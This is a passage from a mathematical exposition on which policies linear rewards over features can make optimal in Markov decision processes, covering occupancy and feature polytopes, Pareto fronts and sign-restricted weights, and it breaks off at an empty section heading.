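Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each return is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. The weights (0, −1) then separate SS, SM and MS, whose returns are 0, −0.5 and −0.5, from MM, whose return is −2. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), a reward and a threshold can separate the two groups exactly when the convex hulls of their occupancy measures do not meet. On the kite, thirteen of the fifteen sets pass this test, and the two diagonals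 still fail because they cross.

Two rewards, each with a threshold, can express the XOR task. A policy passes if its discounted number of moves is at least 0.25 and at most 1. SM and MS pass with 0.5 each, while SS fails with 0 and MM fails with 2. But some randomised policies also pass, and the task becomes a pair of constraints with nothing to maximise.

### Searching for a reward

For larger problems, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Its input is an environment without a reward and a set of acceptable deterministic policies. The version that requires equal returns works as follows:

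1. List the "fringe", the unacceptable deterministic policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the occupancy measure of every acceptable and every fringe policy.
3. Treat the reward for each state-action pair as an unknown. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every fringe policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming to make ε as large as possible, with some bound on the rewards because doubling them all doubles ε.
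5. If the largest ε is positive, return the reward. Otherwise no reward works.

Constraining the fringe is enough because any suboptimal policy can reach an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in a single state. A series that starts outside the acceptable set and ends inside it must pass through the fringe, which the constraints place below the acceptable policies. No series of improvements can leave the set, because the first policy outside it would be in the fringe and therefore worse. For the XOR task, the fringe is SS and MM. A weighted average of their returns equals the common return of SM and MS, so SS and MM cannot both have lower returns, and the largest ε is zero.

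Each policy has |S|(|A|−1) neighbours that differ from it in one state. The proof in Abel and colleagues has |A| instead, which leaves out the number of states, but the linear program is small either way. The algorithm also works for a fixed list of features if the weights are the unknowns and feature expectations replace occupancy measures. The fringe argument still holds because a linear reward is still a reward on state-action pairs.

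To see how often tasks are expressible, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random policy sets for each setting and ran the algorithm on each set. The default environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the size of the policy set, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the weaker requirement, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more.

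Part of this follows from counting faces. Four states and three actions give 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs. If every policy visits every state, a pair can be exactly the optimal set only if the two policies differ in a single state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. Of the 85,320 sets of three, 108 can be the optimal set, or about 0.13%. No set of five can be, because the number of deterministic policies on a face is a product of four whole numbers between 1 and 3, which can't equal five. These counts don't depend on the discount factor. They depend heavily on the size of the set, but the appendix describes the default size inconsistently, both as two policies and as a random number of policies.

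The environments were tiny, and the trends may be specific to them. A random set of policies also doesn't much resemble a task that a person would want done. A more practical limit is that the designer must know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same two actions have opposite effects, so the action that keeps the agent in place in one environment moves it in the other. One policy therefore takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there in the first environment, but takes it to state 2 and keeps it there in the second. If rewards depend only on states, each environment has a reward that makes this policy optimal, but no single reward makes it optimal in both.

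### Keeping every vertex within reach

Yang studies a planner who must choose a "menu" of first actions before learning the reward weights. After learning them, the planner can take any action on the menu and plan freely from there. The menu is exact if restricting the first action never lowers the best achievable reward, whatever the weights. Yang proves that a menu is exact if and only if its continuations reach every vertex of the feature polytope.

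If the feature expectations of a set of policies include every vertex of the polytope, the set contains an optimal policy for any linear reward, because every optimal face includes at least one vertex. If the set misses a vertex, some reward weights make that vertex the only maximiser, and every policy in the set is suboptimal under those weights.

Yang's example is a logistics terminal with four departure bays and two features. The bays lead to these totals:

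| Bay | Achievable totals | Vertices reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) | (0, 0), (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 2), (2, 2) | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| C | (0, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| D | (2, 0), (2, 2) | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The feature polytope is a square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). No single bay reaches all four corners, and the only pairs that do are A with B and C with D. The remaining total, (1, 2), is halfway along the top side. It ties for the maximum when w₁ = 0 and w₂ ≥ 0, but it cannot replace (0, 2) or (2, 2).

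It can still reduce the loss. The menu of A and C misses only the vertex (2, 2). Under weights (1, 1), that vertex is worth 4 and the best total on the menu, (1, 2), is worth 3, so the loss is 1. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss of a menu equals the largest distance from a missed vertex to the convex hull of the menu's totals, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the coordinates. That distance is 1 here, so no weights in this range cause a larger loss than (1, 1).

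To check whether a menu is exact, it is enough to test one weight vector per vertex, chosen so that the vertex is the sole maximiser. For the square, the four vectors (±1, ±1) are enough, but in general they are not. Yang gives an example with totals (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2) and a menu that reaches only the first two. The menu loses nothing under any of the four vectors, but it loses 1 under (1, 0). Yang recommends testing facet normals, which are directions perpendicular to a side, and calls (1, 0) one of them. However, (1, 0) is not an outward normal to any side; it lies inside the normal cone of (1, 2). Testing the outward normals would miss the loss, because (1, 2) at best ties with another vertex under them.

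A planner who stores complete policies needs at least one for each vertex, so the two-state example needs all four deterministic policies. A menu of first actions can be much shorter. If one first action leads to ten successive yes-or-no choices, each controlling a different feature, the feature polytope has 1,024 vertices. The planner would need to store 1,024 policies, while a menu containing only that first action is exact.

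## Policies that are optimal for no weight vector

In the two-state example, each of the four deterministic policies is the sole optimum for some weights on the two features. Most other policies are not. The position of a policy's feature expectations in the feature polytope decides which weights can make it optimal, and there are three cases. (We assume that at least one feature has different totals under different policies, since otherwise all weights are trivial.)

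A policy is strictly selectable if its feature expectations are a vertex. Some weights then give it a higher return than every policy with different feature expectations. A policy is selectable only in a tie if its feature expectations are on a proper face (any face except the whole polytope) but not at a vertex. Non-trivial weights can make it optimal, but they also make policies with other feature expectations optimal. Yang's point (1, 2), halfway along the top side of a square, is an example. A policy is never selectable if its feature expectations are on no proper face. Only trivial weights then make it optimal.

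The table classifies six policies, first with both features and then with x, the time in state 1, as the only feature.

| Policy | (x, y) | Both features | Only x |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | (1, 0) | strictly selectable | never selectable |
| SM | (1.5, 0.5) | strictly selectable | strictly selectable |
| MS | (0.5, 0.5) | strictly selectable | strictly selectable |
| MM | (1, 2) | strictly selectable | never selectable |
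| Stay in state 1, flip a coin in state 2 | (4/3, 1/3) | only in a tie | never selectable |
| Flip a coin in both states | (1, 1) | never selectable | never selectable |

With x as the only feature, the polytope is the segment from 0.5 to 1.5. Its only proper faces are its two endpoints, so no policy is selectable only in a tie.

If the designer can reward every state-action pair separately, any deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. Skalse and Abate therefore call the problem "rather trivial" in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. It is not trivial when the list of features is fixed, as SS and MM show.

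### Why trivial weights do not count

Trivial weights make every policy optimal, so if they counted, no policy would be unselectable. Excluding only the zero vector would not be enough, because some sets of features also have nonzero trivial weights. The margin ε in Abel and colleagues' algorithm also serves to exclude trivial weights, because without it the zero reward would satisfy every constraint.

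Policies with the same feature expectations always belong to the same class. If two policies share a vertex, for instance, both are strictly selectable.

### The full-support criterion

A full-support policy gives every action positive probability in every state. We assume that every state is reachable under some policy, since we can delete any other state without changing any totals. Then a policy is never selectable if and only if some full-support policy has the same feature expectations.

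For the first half of the proof, suppose that a full-support policy σ has the same feature expectations as π, and that weights w make π optimal with return M. Then σ also has return M. Let ρ be any other policy, and write d_σ and d_ρ for the two occupancy measures. All entries of d_σ are positive, so for a small enough t > 0 the measure

d_σ + t(d_σ − d_ρ)

has no negative entries. It also satisfies the flow equations, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's return is M + t(M − return of ρ). This cannot exceed M, so ρ must also have return M. The same holds for every ρ, so w is trivial.

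For the second half, suppose that π is never selectable, and let u be the uniformly random policy, which gives all actions in a state the same probability. If u has the same feature expectations as π, it is the full-support policy we need. Otherwise, extend the segment from μ(u) to μ(π) slightly beyond μ(π). A short enough extension stays inside the polytope. If it did not, it would leave through a flat side that contains μ(π) but not μ(u). The weights perpendicular to that side, pointing outwards, would then make π optimal and give u a lower return, so π would be selectable after all. The polytope therefore contains a point ν beyond μ(π), and

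μ(π) = λμ(u) + (1 − λ)ν for some λ between 0 and 1.

Let d be an occupancy measure with feature expectations ν. The mixture λd_u + (1 − λ)d has feature expectations μ(π), and all its entries are positive because those of d_u are. Dividing each entry by the total for its state gives a full-support policy with the same feature expectations as π.

The criterion is an instance of a general theorem that a linear map sends the relative interior of any convex set onto the relative interior of its image (Mordukhovich and Nam, 2015, *Geometric Approach to Convex Subdifferential Calculus*). The relative interior of a polytope is what remains after removing all its proper faces. For the occupancy polytope, it consists of the measures with only positive entries, which are those of the full-support policies. For the feature polytope, it consists of the feature expectations of the never-selectable policies.

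The word "relative" matters when the polytope is flat. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out, the ordinary interior of a convex set is often empty. If the features are the times spent in the two states, which always add up to 2, the polytope is a segment in the plane. Its ordinary interior is empty, but its relative interior is the segment without its endpoints, which contains both SS and MM.

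### Two checks

Suppose x is the only feature. The uniformly random policy is equally likely to be in either state at every step, so it has x = 1. SS and MM also have x = 1, so by the criterion neither is selectable. The returns confirm this. With a weight of w on x, SS and MM both earn w, while SM earns 1.5w and MS earns 0.5w, so SM does better than both when w is positive and MS does better when w is negative.

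The result covers every reward that depends only on the state. If the reward per step is r₁ in state 1 and r₂ in state 2, the return is r₁x + r₂(2 − x), which equals (r₁ − r₂)x plus a constant. So if r₁ ≠ r₂, never moving and moving at every step are both suboptimal.

The matching policy need not be uniformly random. If the agent always starts in state 1, x is 4/3 for MM but 3/2 for the uniformly random policy. MM instead matches a full-support policy that moves with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, so MM is still never selectable. But SS now shares the vertex x = 2 with SM and is strictly selectable, even though the features and transitions have not changed.

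### Finding the weights by linear programming

In a larger problem, we can test a policy π with a linear program. The unknowns are the weights w and one number V(s) for each state. They must satisfy

1. V(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) for every state s and action a,
2. Σ p₀(s)V(s) = w·μ(π),
3. w·(μ(π) − μ(u)) = 1,

where u is again the uniformly random policy. Here φ(s, a) is the list of feature values for the pair, and the sum in the first line runs over next states s′.

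The constraints in the first line are the Bellman inequalities. Each requires V(s) to be at least the reward for one step plus the discounted average of V at the next state. If we multiply each inequality by the matching entry of any policy's occupancy measure and add them up, the V terms combine to Σ p₀(s)V(s) by the flow equations, so this sum is at least the return of every policy. The second constraint requires π to reach that bound, which makes π optimal. Conversely, if π is optimal, we can satisfy the constraints by taking V(s) to be the highest return from state s.

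The third constraint rules out trivial weights, for which the left side would be 0. It keeps all non-trivial weights that make π optimal, up to rescaling. Under such weights u is not optimal, because u has full support and an optimal full-support policy makes every policy optimal. The left side is therefore positive, and we can rescale the weights to make it 1. A simpler rule, such as requiring the weights to sum to 1, would not exclude all trivial weights. For example, equal weights of 1/5 on the five road positions in Abbeel and Ng's simulator sum to 1 but are trivial.

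The program has a solution exactly when π is strictly selectable or selectable only in a tie. It has k + |S| unknowns, |S||A| inequalities and two equations, so its size is polynomial even though there can be |A|^|S| deterministic policies.

With x as the only feature and the original random start, the third constraint for SM is 0.5w = 1, so w = 2. The values V(1) = 4 and V(2) = 2 satisfy the inequalities, and their average, 3, equals the return 2 × 1.5. For SS the third constraint becomes 0 = 1, so there is no solution.

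For MM with a fixed start in state 1, we have 4/3 − 3/2 = −1/6, so w = −6. The return of MM is then −8, and the second constraint requires V(1) = −8. But the inequality for staying in state 2 gives V(2) ≥ 0, so the inequality for moving out of state 1 gives V(1) ≥ −6, which contradicts V(1) = −8.

When the program has no solution, a second program can find the full-support policy that proves this. It maximizes the smallest entry over all occupancy measures with feature expectations μ(π). The maximum is positive exactly when π is never selectable. For SS with only x, the uniformly random policy gives the best measure, with 0.5 in each entry.

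To tell a vertex from a tie, we can look for two occupancy measures whose feature expectations average to μ(π) and differ as much as possible in one feature. If the largest possible difference is zero for every feature, μ(π) is a vertex. The policy at (4/3, 1/3) is not at a vertex, because the two measures can have feature expectations (1.5, 0.5) and (7/6, 1/6), which differ by 1/3 in each feature.

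Abel and colleagues' algorithm tests a slightly different condition, which is that the chosen policy beats every neighbour by a positive margin. If the only feature is the number of moves out of state 1, SS and SM share a vertex. SS is then strictly selectable, but it ties with SM under every weight vector, so the algorithm finds no suitable weights for SS alone.

Testing one policy is much easier than checking that a set of policies covers every vertex. Yang proves that checking whether a menu of first actions is exact is coNP-complete, even with only two first actions, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. In the proof, each way of setting D yes-or-no variables gives a separate vertex, so there are 2^D vertices to cover. The difficulty is in finding a missed vertex, since a linear program can quickly confirm the miss once someone points it out.

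### What puts a policy out of reach

One cause is an action that only averages the effects of others. Suppose the agent has a third action in each state, "toss", which flips a fair coin and then stays or moves. The second feature still counts actual moves, so a toss counts as half a move on average. The return from tossing is the average of the returns from staying and moving, so it cannot be higher than both.

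The policy that tosses in state 1 and moves in state 2 lies at (1.2, 1.4), on the edge from SM to MM. It is optimal only for weights in the direction (3, 1), where SM and MM are also optimal. The policy that tosses in both states lies at (1, 1), in the interior of the kite. It would be optimal only if staying and moving tied in both states, which happens only under trivial weights. So it is never selectable, even though it is deterministic.

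A compromise can also be out of reach when more extreme options surround it. Suppose a delivery robot makes a single choice among four routes, so γ = 0, and the features are scores for speed and safety. One route scores (10, 0), another (0, 10), a third is bad in both respects at (0, 0), and the compromise scores (4, 4). Since

(4, 4) = 0.4 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 0),

the return of the compromise is an average of the other three returns. It can be the highest only if all three are equal, which requires both weights to be zero. Plenty of people would take the compromise route, but no linear reward on these scores makes it optimal unless all the routes tie.

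Small changes to the numbers change the compromise's class. If the compromise were at (5, 5), it would tie with the fast and safe routes under equal positive weights. At (6, 6), it would be the only optimum under those weights. If it stayed at (4, 4) but the bad route did not exist, it would be a vertex, but only weights such as (−1, −1), which penalise both speed and safety, would make it optimal. A designer who allows only non-negative weights could not use them.

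The third cause is a missing feature. SS makes the fewest moves of any policy, so a penalty for moving selects it. If the designer leaves out the number of moves, the only remaining feature is the time in state 1. SS is exactly average on that feature, so no weight on it selects SS. MM, which makes the most moves, becomes unselectable for the same reason.

Two policies can still be optimal for some weight vector when the features don't distinguish between them. For example, if the only feature counts moves out of state 1, the designer can make both SS and SM optimal with the same weight.

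### Policies that randomise

A full-support policy is never selectable, whatever the features, because it matches itself and so meets the criterion for non-selectability. Policies that randomise in only some states can be optimal for informative weights, but their occupancy measures are never uniquely optimal.

Suppose that π randomises in a state s that it visits. For each action a that it sometimes takes there, let π_a be the policy that always takes a in s and otherwise agrees with π, and let n_a be the discounted time that π_a spends in s. Mixing the occupancy measures of these policies with weights proportional to π(a | s)/n_a gives the occupancy measure of π, because dividing each state-action entry of the mixture by the total for its state gives π. The return of π is therefore the same weighted average of the returns of the policies π_a, so π is optimal only if every π_a is optimal.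 The policies π_a have different occupancy measures because they take different actions in s.

For the policy that stays in state 1 and flips a coin in state 2, the two alternatives are SS and SM. They spend 1 and 0.5 units of time in state 2, so their shares are proportional to 0.5/1 and 0.5/0.5, which gives 1/3 for SS and 2/3 for SM. Mixing (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) in these shares gives (4/3, 1/3), as in the table. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that only deterministic policies have occupancy measures that are vertices, which also implies the general result.

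With few features, a randomising policy can still be strictly selectable. For example, if the features count only moves out of state 1, the policy that stays in state 1 and flips a coin in state 2 is strictly selectable, but the reward gives the agent no reason to flip the coin.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Eysenbach and colleagues study rewards that depend only on the state. The features are then the discounted times spent in each state, which we get by summing the occupancy measure over actions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) does the same with long-run frequencies of states and actions, and shows that the resulting state distributions also form a polytope.

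Every reward on states has an optimal policy at a vertex of this smaller polytope. But Eysenbach and colleagues note that some deterministic policies are not at vertices, so searching through all deterministic policies can be wasteful. In the two-state example, two of the four deterministic policies, SS and MM, are at the midpoint of a segment.

Eysenbach and colleagues suggest handling rewards on actions by including the previous action in the state. This works in the two-state example because each move then appears one step later, with a discounted total of 0.5y, so the kite reappears at half its height and all four policies are at vertices again. In general, the state must also record the previous state, since the designer may want to reward an action in one state and penalise it in another.

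Their main subject is skill learning, in which an algorithm collects a set of policies, called skills, before anyone supplies a reward. One family of methods maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states the agent visits, which measures how much an observer learns about the skill from seeing the agent's state. It equals the average divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between each skill's state distribution and the average of these distributions over all skills.

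Eysenbach and colleagues prove that these methods find only vertices. If a skill is not at a vertex, we can replace it with the vertices that mix to form it, in the same proportions. The average distribution stays the same, but the skills are further from it, so the mutual information increases. In the two-state example, SM spends three quarters of its discounted time in state 1 and MS spends one quarter. Using each with probability one half gives a mutual information of about 0.19 bits. SS and MM divide their time equally between the states, as the average does, so including either would lower the mutual information.

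The methods also find few vertices. At the optimum, all the skills in use have the same divergence from the average distribution. That distribution has |S| − 1 free parameters, and the shared divergence brings the number of unknowns to |S|. Each skill adds one equation, so more than |S| distinct skills could satisfy the equations only by coincidence. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that no such coincidence occurs and conclude that there are at most |S| distinct skills. If the algorithm is set to learn more, it learns duplicates. The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| vertices, so the skills generally miss some policies that a reward on states could make optimal.

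The bound assumes that the algorithm can choose any policy, but neural networks with limited capacity may not be able to. Even under this assumption, one of Eysenbach and colleagues' three-state examples has only two skills. Another has six vertices, and the skills cover only three of them. Including actions in the mutual information does not add any. They also consider rewarding one state-action pair at a time and collecting the optimal policies. In a three-state example, none of these policies is optimal when the agent is rewarded for being in either of two states.

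## What changes when weights must be non-negative

Designers often know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward before they know by how much. For a careful driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator, for instance, collisions get a negative weight, whatever its size. If the designer replaces each unwanted feature with its negative, more of every feature is better, so all the weights must be non-negative.

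Planners with several objectives usually assume that weights are non-negative. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, require positive weights that sum to 1 (the sum only fixes the scale). In their example of a mine, each feature is the expected number of kilos of one mineral, and the weights are the minerals' prices. The prices change daily but are never negative, because having more of a mineral is never worse.

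With restricted signs, a policy is selectable only if its normal cone (the weights that make it optimal) contains non-trivial weights with the permitted signs. If all weights must be non-negative, that leaves only the part of the boundary that faces up and to the right. On the kite, MM is optimal when w₂ ≥ w₁/3 and SM when w₂ ≤ w₁/3, and the whole edge between them is optimal in the direction (3, 1). The only non-negative weights that make SS or MS optimal are (0, 0). Other choices of sign leave other pairs:

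| Time in state 1 | Moves | Deterministic policies that remain |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ ≥ 0 | w₂ ≥ 0 | SM, MM |
| w₁ ≥ 0 | w₂ ≤ 0 | SS, SM |
| w₁ ≤ 0 | w₂ ≥ 0 | MS, MM |
| w₁ ≤ 0 | w₂ ≤ 0 | SS, MS |

### A compromise that only negative weights select

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three outcomes with feature vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and the compromise (1.5, 1.5). The return of the compromise is 1.5(w₁ + w₂), while the returns of the other two average 2(w₁ + w₂). So if the weights are non-negative and not both zero, at least one of the other two has a higher return than the compromise.

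The point (1.5, 1.5) is still a vertex, but only weights that penalise both features, such as (−1, −1), select it. The same is true of the delivery robot's compromise route when there is no bad route.

If (0, 0) is also available, the compromise is in the interior of the polytope and is never selectable. This makes no difference to a designer with non-negative weights, who already could not select the compromise.

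### Do weighted sums miss good policies?

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every feature and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it. If the agent can't randomise, the compromise is Pareto-optimal because each extreme outcome is worse than it on one feature, but no non-negative weights select it.

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation call such points unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) defines a supported point as one that is optimal for some weighted sum with positive weights, and an unsupported point as a Pareto-optimal point that is optimal for no such sum. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) warns that several conflicting definitions are in circulation. A point can be on the boundary of the convex hull and still be unsupported. The compromise is a corner of the hull, but it is optimal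 only when at least one weight is negative. *Biobjective optimization with M-convex functions* (2025) reports that in problems with many discrete choices, the number of unsupported points can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

Roijers and colleagues illustrate a standard objection to linear rewards with a mine owner who has three policies: mine one mineral, mine the other, or go to a poorer site that has both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals, even though no prices make it the most profitable.

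However, the agent can randomise. A fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) gives (2, 2) on average, which dominates (1.5, 1.5). More generally, for every unsupported policy, some mixture of supported policies matches or dominates it. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the full set of Pareto-optimal deterministic policies only when it must prepare for unknown preferences, knows just that more of each feature is better, and may not randomise. Otherwise it can store one optimal policy for each possible weight vector. For the kite with non-negative weights, SM and MM are enough.

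An agent that acts repeatedly doesn't always need to randomise. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) per step. With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives (10, 10), while alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2). The alternating policy depends on the time step, but for any such policy there is a randomised policy that depends only on the current state and has the same totals.

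The reply has limits, though. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. The mixture also reaches (2, 2) only on average, because each time one client gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If the owner cares about the worse-off client, the mixture is worth 2 when judged by the clients' average amounts but 0 when judged by what happens each time, while the compromise is worth 1.5 either way. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) also says that mixtures recover all Pareto-optimal policies, but it stresses that this optimality concerns expected returns.

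An owner who rejects the mixture on these grounds needs a nonlinear objective. One option is to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With equal weights and the ideal point (4, 4), the compromise is the best of the three outcomes, because its largest shortfall is 2.5 and each extreme's is 4. But such an objective is not a sum of rewards over time, so the usual methods for solving MDPs do not apply.

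### The Pareto lemma and zero weights

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that acts for two people. Their "Polytope Lemma" states that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two if and only if it maximises w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ for some non-negative weights that sum to 1, where E₁ and E₂ are the two people's expected utilities. The proof assumes that the agent can choose among policies at random before it starts, which makes the set of achievable pairs (E₁, E₂) a convex polytope.

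As stated, the lemma is slightly too strong, because one of the weights may be zero. In Yang's square with corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the weights (0, 1) make the whole top side optimal, including (0, 2), which (2, 2) dominates. With a zero weight, we can conclude only that the policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on every feature. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that non-negative weights guarantee weak Pareto optimality and that strictly positive weights guarantee Pareto optimality.

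For a polytope, the exact statement is that a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is optimal for some strictly positive weights. One direction is immediate, since a dominating point would have a higher return under such weights. For the other, let μ be Pareto-optimal, and maximise the sum of the coordinates of ν over all points ν in the polytope with νᵢ ≥ μᵢ for every i. The maximum is at μ itself, because any other such point would dominate it. By linear-programming duality, there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that μ also maximises

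Σ νᵢ + Σ λᵢ(νᵢ − μᵢ)

over the whole polytope. Apart from a constant, this is a linear reward with weights wᵢ = 1 + λᵢ, which are all at least 1. For SM, λ = (2, 0) works and gives the weights (3, 1).

This implication can fail for sets with curved sides. For example, the top point of a disc is Pareto-optimal, but it is optimal only for weights that are positive multiples of (0, 1).

In Critch and Russell's setting, the two people may also hold different beliefs, in which case the agent's choice can depend on when it applies the weights. In their example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If the agent gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 27, more than the 20 from sharing. An agent that puts equal weights on these prior expectations therefore chooses the bet. If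 it instead applies equal weights after seeing the colour, it splits the cake, because splitting has a weighted value of 20 and giving the whole cake to one person has a weighted value of only 15.

### Computing the whole front

The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal points. On the kite it is the edge from SM to MM. With three or more features, a vertex may lie on an edge of the front even if none of the flat sides that meet at the vertex belong to the front. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that a face lies on the front exactly when some non-negative combination of the outward normals of the flat sides that contain the face is strictly positive in every coordinate.

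They use this test in an algorithm for discounted MDPs in which every state has a positive starting probability. The algorithm first solves an MDP to find an optimal policy for one positive weight vector. It then evaluates the deterministic policies that differ from this one in one state, discards any that others dominate, and tests the faces around the current vertex. It repeats these steps from each new vertex on the front without solving another MDP. On the kite, weights (1, 1) give MM, whose neighbours are SM and MS. SM dominates MS, and the edge from MM to SM has the positive normal (3, 1), so the edge belongs to the front. From SM, the only other neighbour is SS, which MM dominates, so the search ends. In tests with five or eight states, five to seven actions and three objectives, the algorithm found every face of the front.

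*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026) covers long-run average costs, which the agent minimises. It assumes that under every policy the process settles into a single recurring group of states. The front is then a continuous surface made of flat pieces, and its vertices come from deterministic policies. The agent can reach any point on an edge between two deterministic policies that differ in one state by randomising in that state alone, and the paper gives a formula for the probability. The same is true with discounting. In the two-state example, the agent must choose to stay with probability 0.6 in state 1 to reach the midpoint between SM and MM. The paper also shows that if lower costs are always better, even a nonlinear objective has its optimum on the front, at a mixture of at most K deterministic policies for K costs.

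The paper claims that every Pareto-optimal vertex is optimal for some strictly positive weights, but its printed proof shows only the converse. The duality argument above proves the missing direction. The paper also claims that the edge between any two neighbouring Pareto-optimal vertices lies on the front, which is false in general. A counterexample has one state and three actions with costs (0, 4), (4, 0) and (1, 1). All three are Pareto-optimal and each is a neighbour of the others, but mixing (0, 4) and (4, 0) equally costs (2, 2), which is worse than (1, 1). Li and colleagues' test would reject the edge between (0, 4) and (4, 0).

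The paper's worked example has only two costs, so its front joins the vertices in order. A sensor tracks a moving system and sends updates over an unreliable channel, and the costs are the average estimation error and the average transmission rate. Each vertex is a threshold policy, which transmits once enough time has passed since the last successful update. Evaluating one threshold after another therefore traces the front without solving any MDP. When 30% of transmissions succeed, a single policy is optimal for every price per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1.

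### Turning signed weights into non-negative ones

Adding features can undo a sign restriction. Yang does this for problems with a fixed number of steps H and features that are 0 or 1 at each step. For each feature f, add its complement 1 − f. If the original total is z, the complement's total is H − z. With a non-negative weight α on the feature and β on its complement, the return is

αz + β(H − z) = (α − β)z + βH.

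The last term is the same for every policy, so the pair acts like a single feature with weight α − β, which can have either sign. For example, α = 0 and β = 3 give a weight of −3. With discounting, 1/(1−γ) replaces H.

In the two-state example, the complements are the time in state 2, which is 2 − x, and the number of stays, which is 2 − y. Rewarding only stays gives returns of 2 for SS, 1.5 for SM and MS, and 0 for MM, so non-negative weights can now select SS. Rewarding only time in state 2 selects MS.

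However, once the features are doubled, Pareto optimality no longer rules out any policy. A policy that is higher on a feature is lower on its complement, so no policy dominates any other. Even the policy that flips a coin in both states becomes Pareto-optimal. This is consistent with the lemma, because equal weights on all four features are strictly positive and make every policy optimal. But those weights are trivial, so the coin-flipping policy is still never selectable.

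### Why the corners of a weight box are not enough

A designer who knows that each weight lies in some range, such as −1 to 1, may test a set of policies only at the extreme combinations of weights. This can give the wrong answer. In Yang's example, the outcomes are (0, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2), and tests at the four corners (±1, ±1) don't detect the loss from dropping (1, 2). That outcome is optimal exactly when w₁ ≥ 2|w₂|, which fails at every corner because both weights have the same size there.

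The kite has the same problem. Suppose the designer keeps only SS and MM. MM is optimal at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and SS is optimal at (1, −1) and (−1, −1), though tied with another policy at each. The pair passes all four tests, but under (1, 0) both policies earn 1 while SM earns 1.5.

The best return is a maximum of linear functions of the weights, so it is convex and is largest at a corner of the box. The loss is the difference between two such maxima, so it need not be convex. Doubling the weights doubles the loss, so the largest loss is on the surface of the box, but it can lie between corners, as it does at (1, 0) in both examples.

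Even when each weight is restricted to the range from 0 to 1, checking only the nonzero corners of that range can still miss an optimal outcome. For example, if the outcomes are (8, 0), (7, 3) and (4, 8), then (8, 0) is optimal under the weights (1, 0), and (4, 8) is optimal under (0, 1) and (1, 1). The outcome (7, 3) is not optimal at any of these corners, but it is optimal under (1, 0.5), where it earns 8.5 and the other two earn 8.

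## What adding a feature does

A designer who cannot select a policy with the existing features can add another. Every policy keeps its old totals and gains one more, so dropping the new coordinate recovers the old polytope.

### The new polytope lies above the old one

If we plot the total of the new feature as height, the heights that policies can reach above each point of the old polytope form an interval. In the two-state example, the old feature x is time in state 1 and the new feature y is the number of moves. The interval above x runs from |x − 1| to 2 − 3|x − 1|. It is longest at x = 1, with SS at the bottom and MM at the top, and shrinks to a single point at each end of the range of x, where MS and SM are.

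The points above an old vertex v form a face of the new polytope. Some weights make v the only maximiser in the old polytope. Giving the new feature weight 0 leaves all returns unchanged, so the maximisers in the new polytope are exactly the points above v. Joswig and Ziegler (1999), in *Neighborly cubical polytopes*, state the same result for faces of any dimension.

If the designer adds one feature, the points above v differ only in height, so they form either a single point or a vertical edge. Adding several features at once can produce a larger face. For example, suppose an agent chooses among five options, and the only feature is 0 for one option and 1 for the other four. If the designer adds two more features that place those four options at the corners of a square, the vertex at 1 becomes a square face.

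The old weight space is the slice of the new one in which the new feature has weight 0. For the kite, this slice is the line w₂ = 0, which passes through the interiors of the normal cones of SM and MS but meets the cones of SS and MM only at the origin. Every nonzero weight vector that makes SS or MM optimal therefore gives the number of moves a nonzero weight.

The outward normals of the flat sides also show which vertices need the new feature. A criterion in *Projected Products of Polytopes* implies that a vertex is the only point above an old vertex exactly when the normals of the sides meeting there include both a positive and a negative weight on the new feature. The sides meeting at SM have normals (1, −1) and (3, 1), so SM meets this condition and does not need the new feature. The sides meeting at SS have normals (1, −1) and (−1, −1), which both put negative weight on the new feature,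 so SS needs it.

### What can only grow

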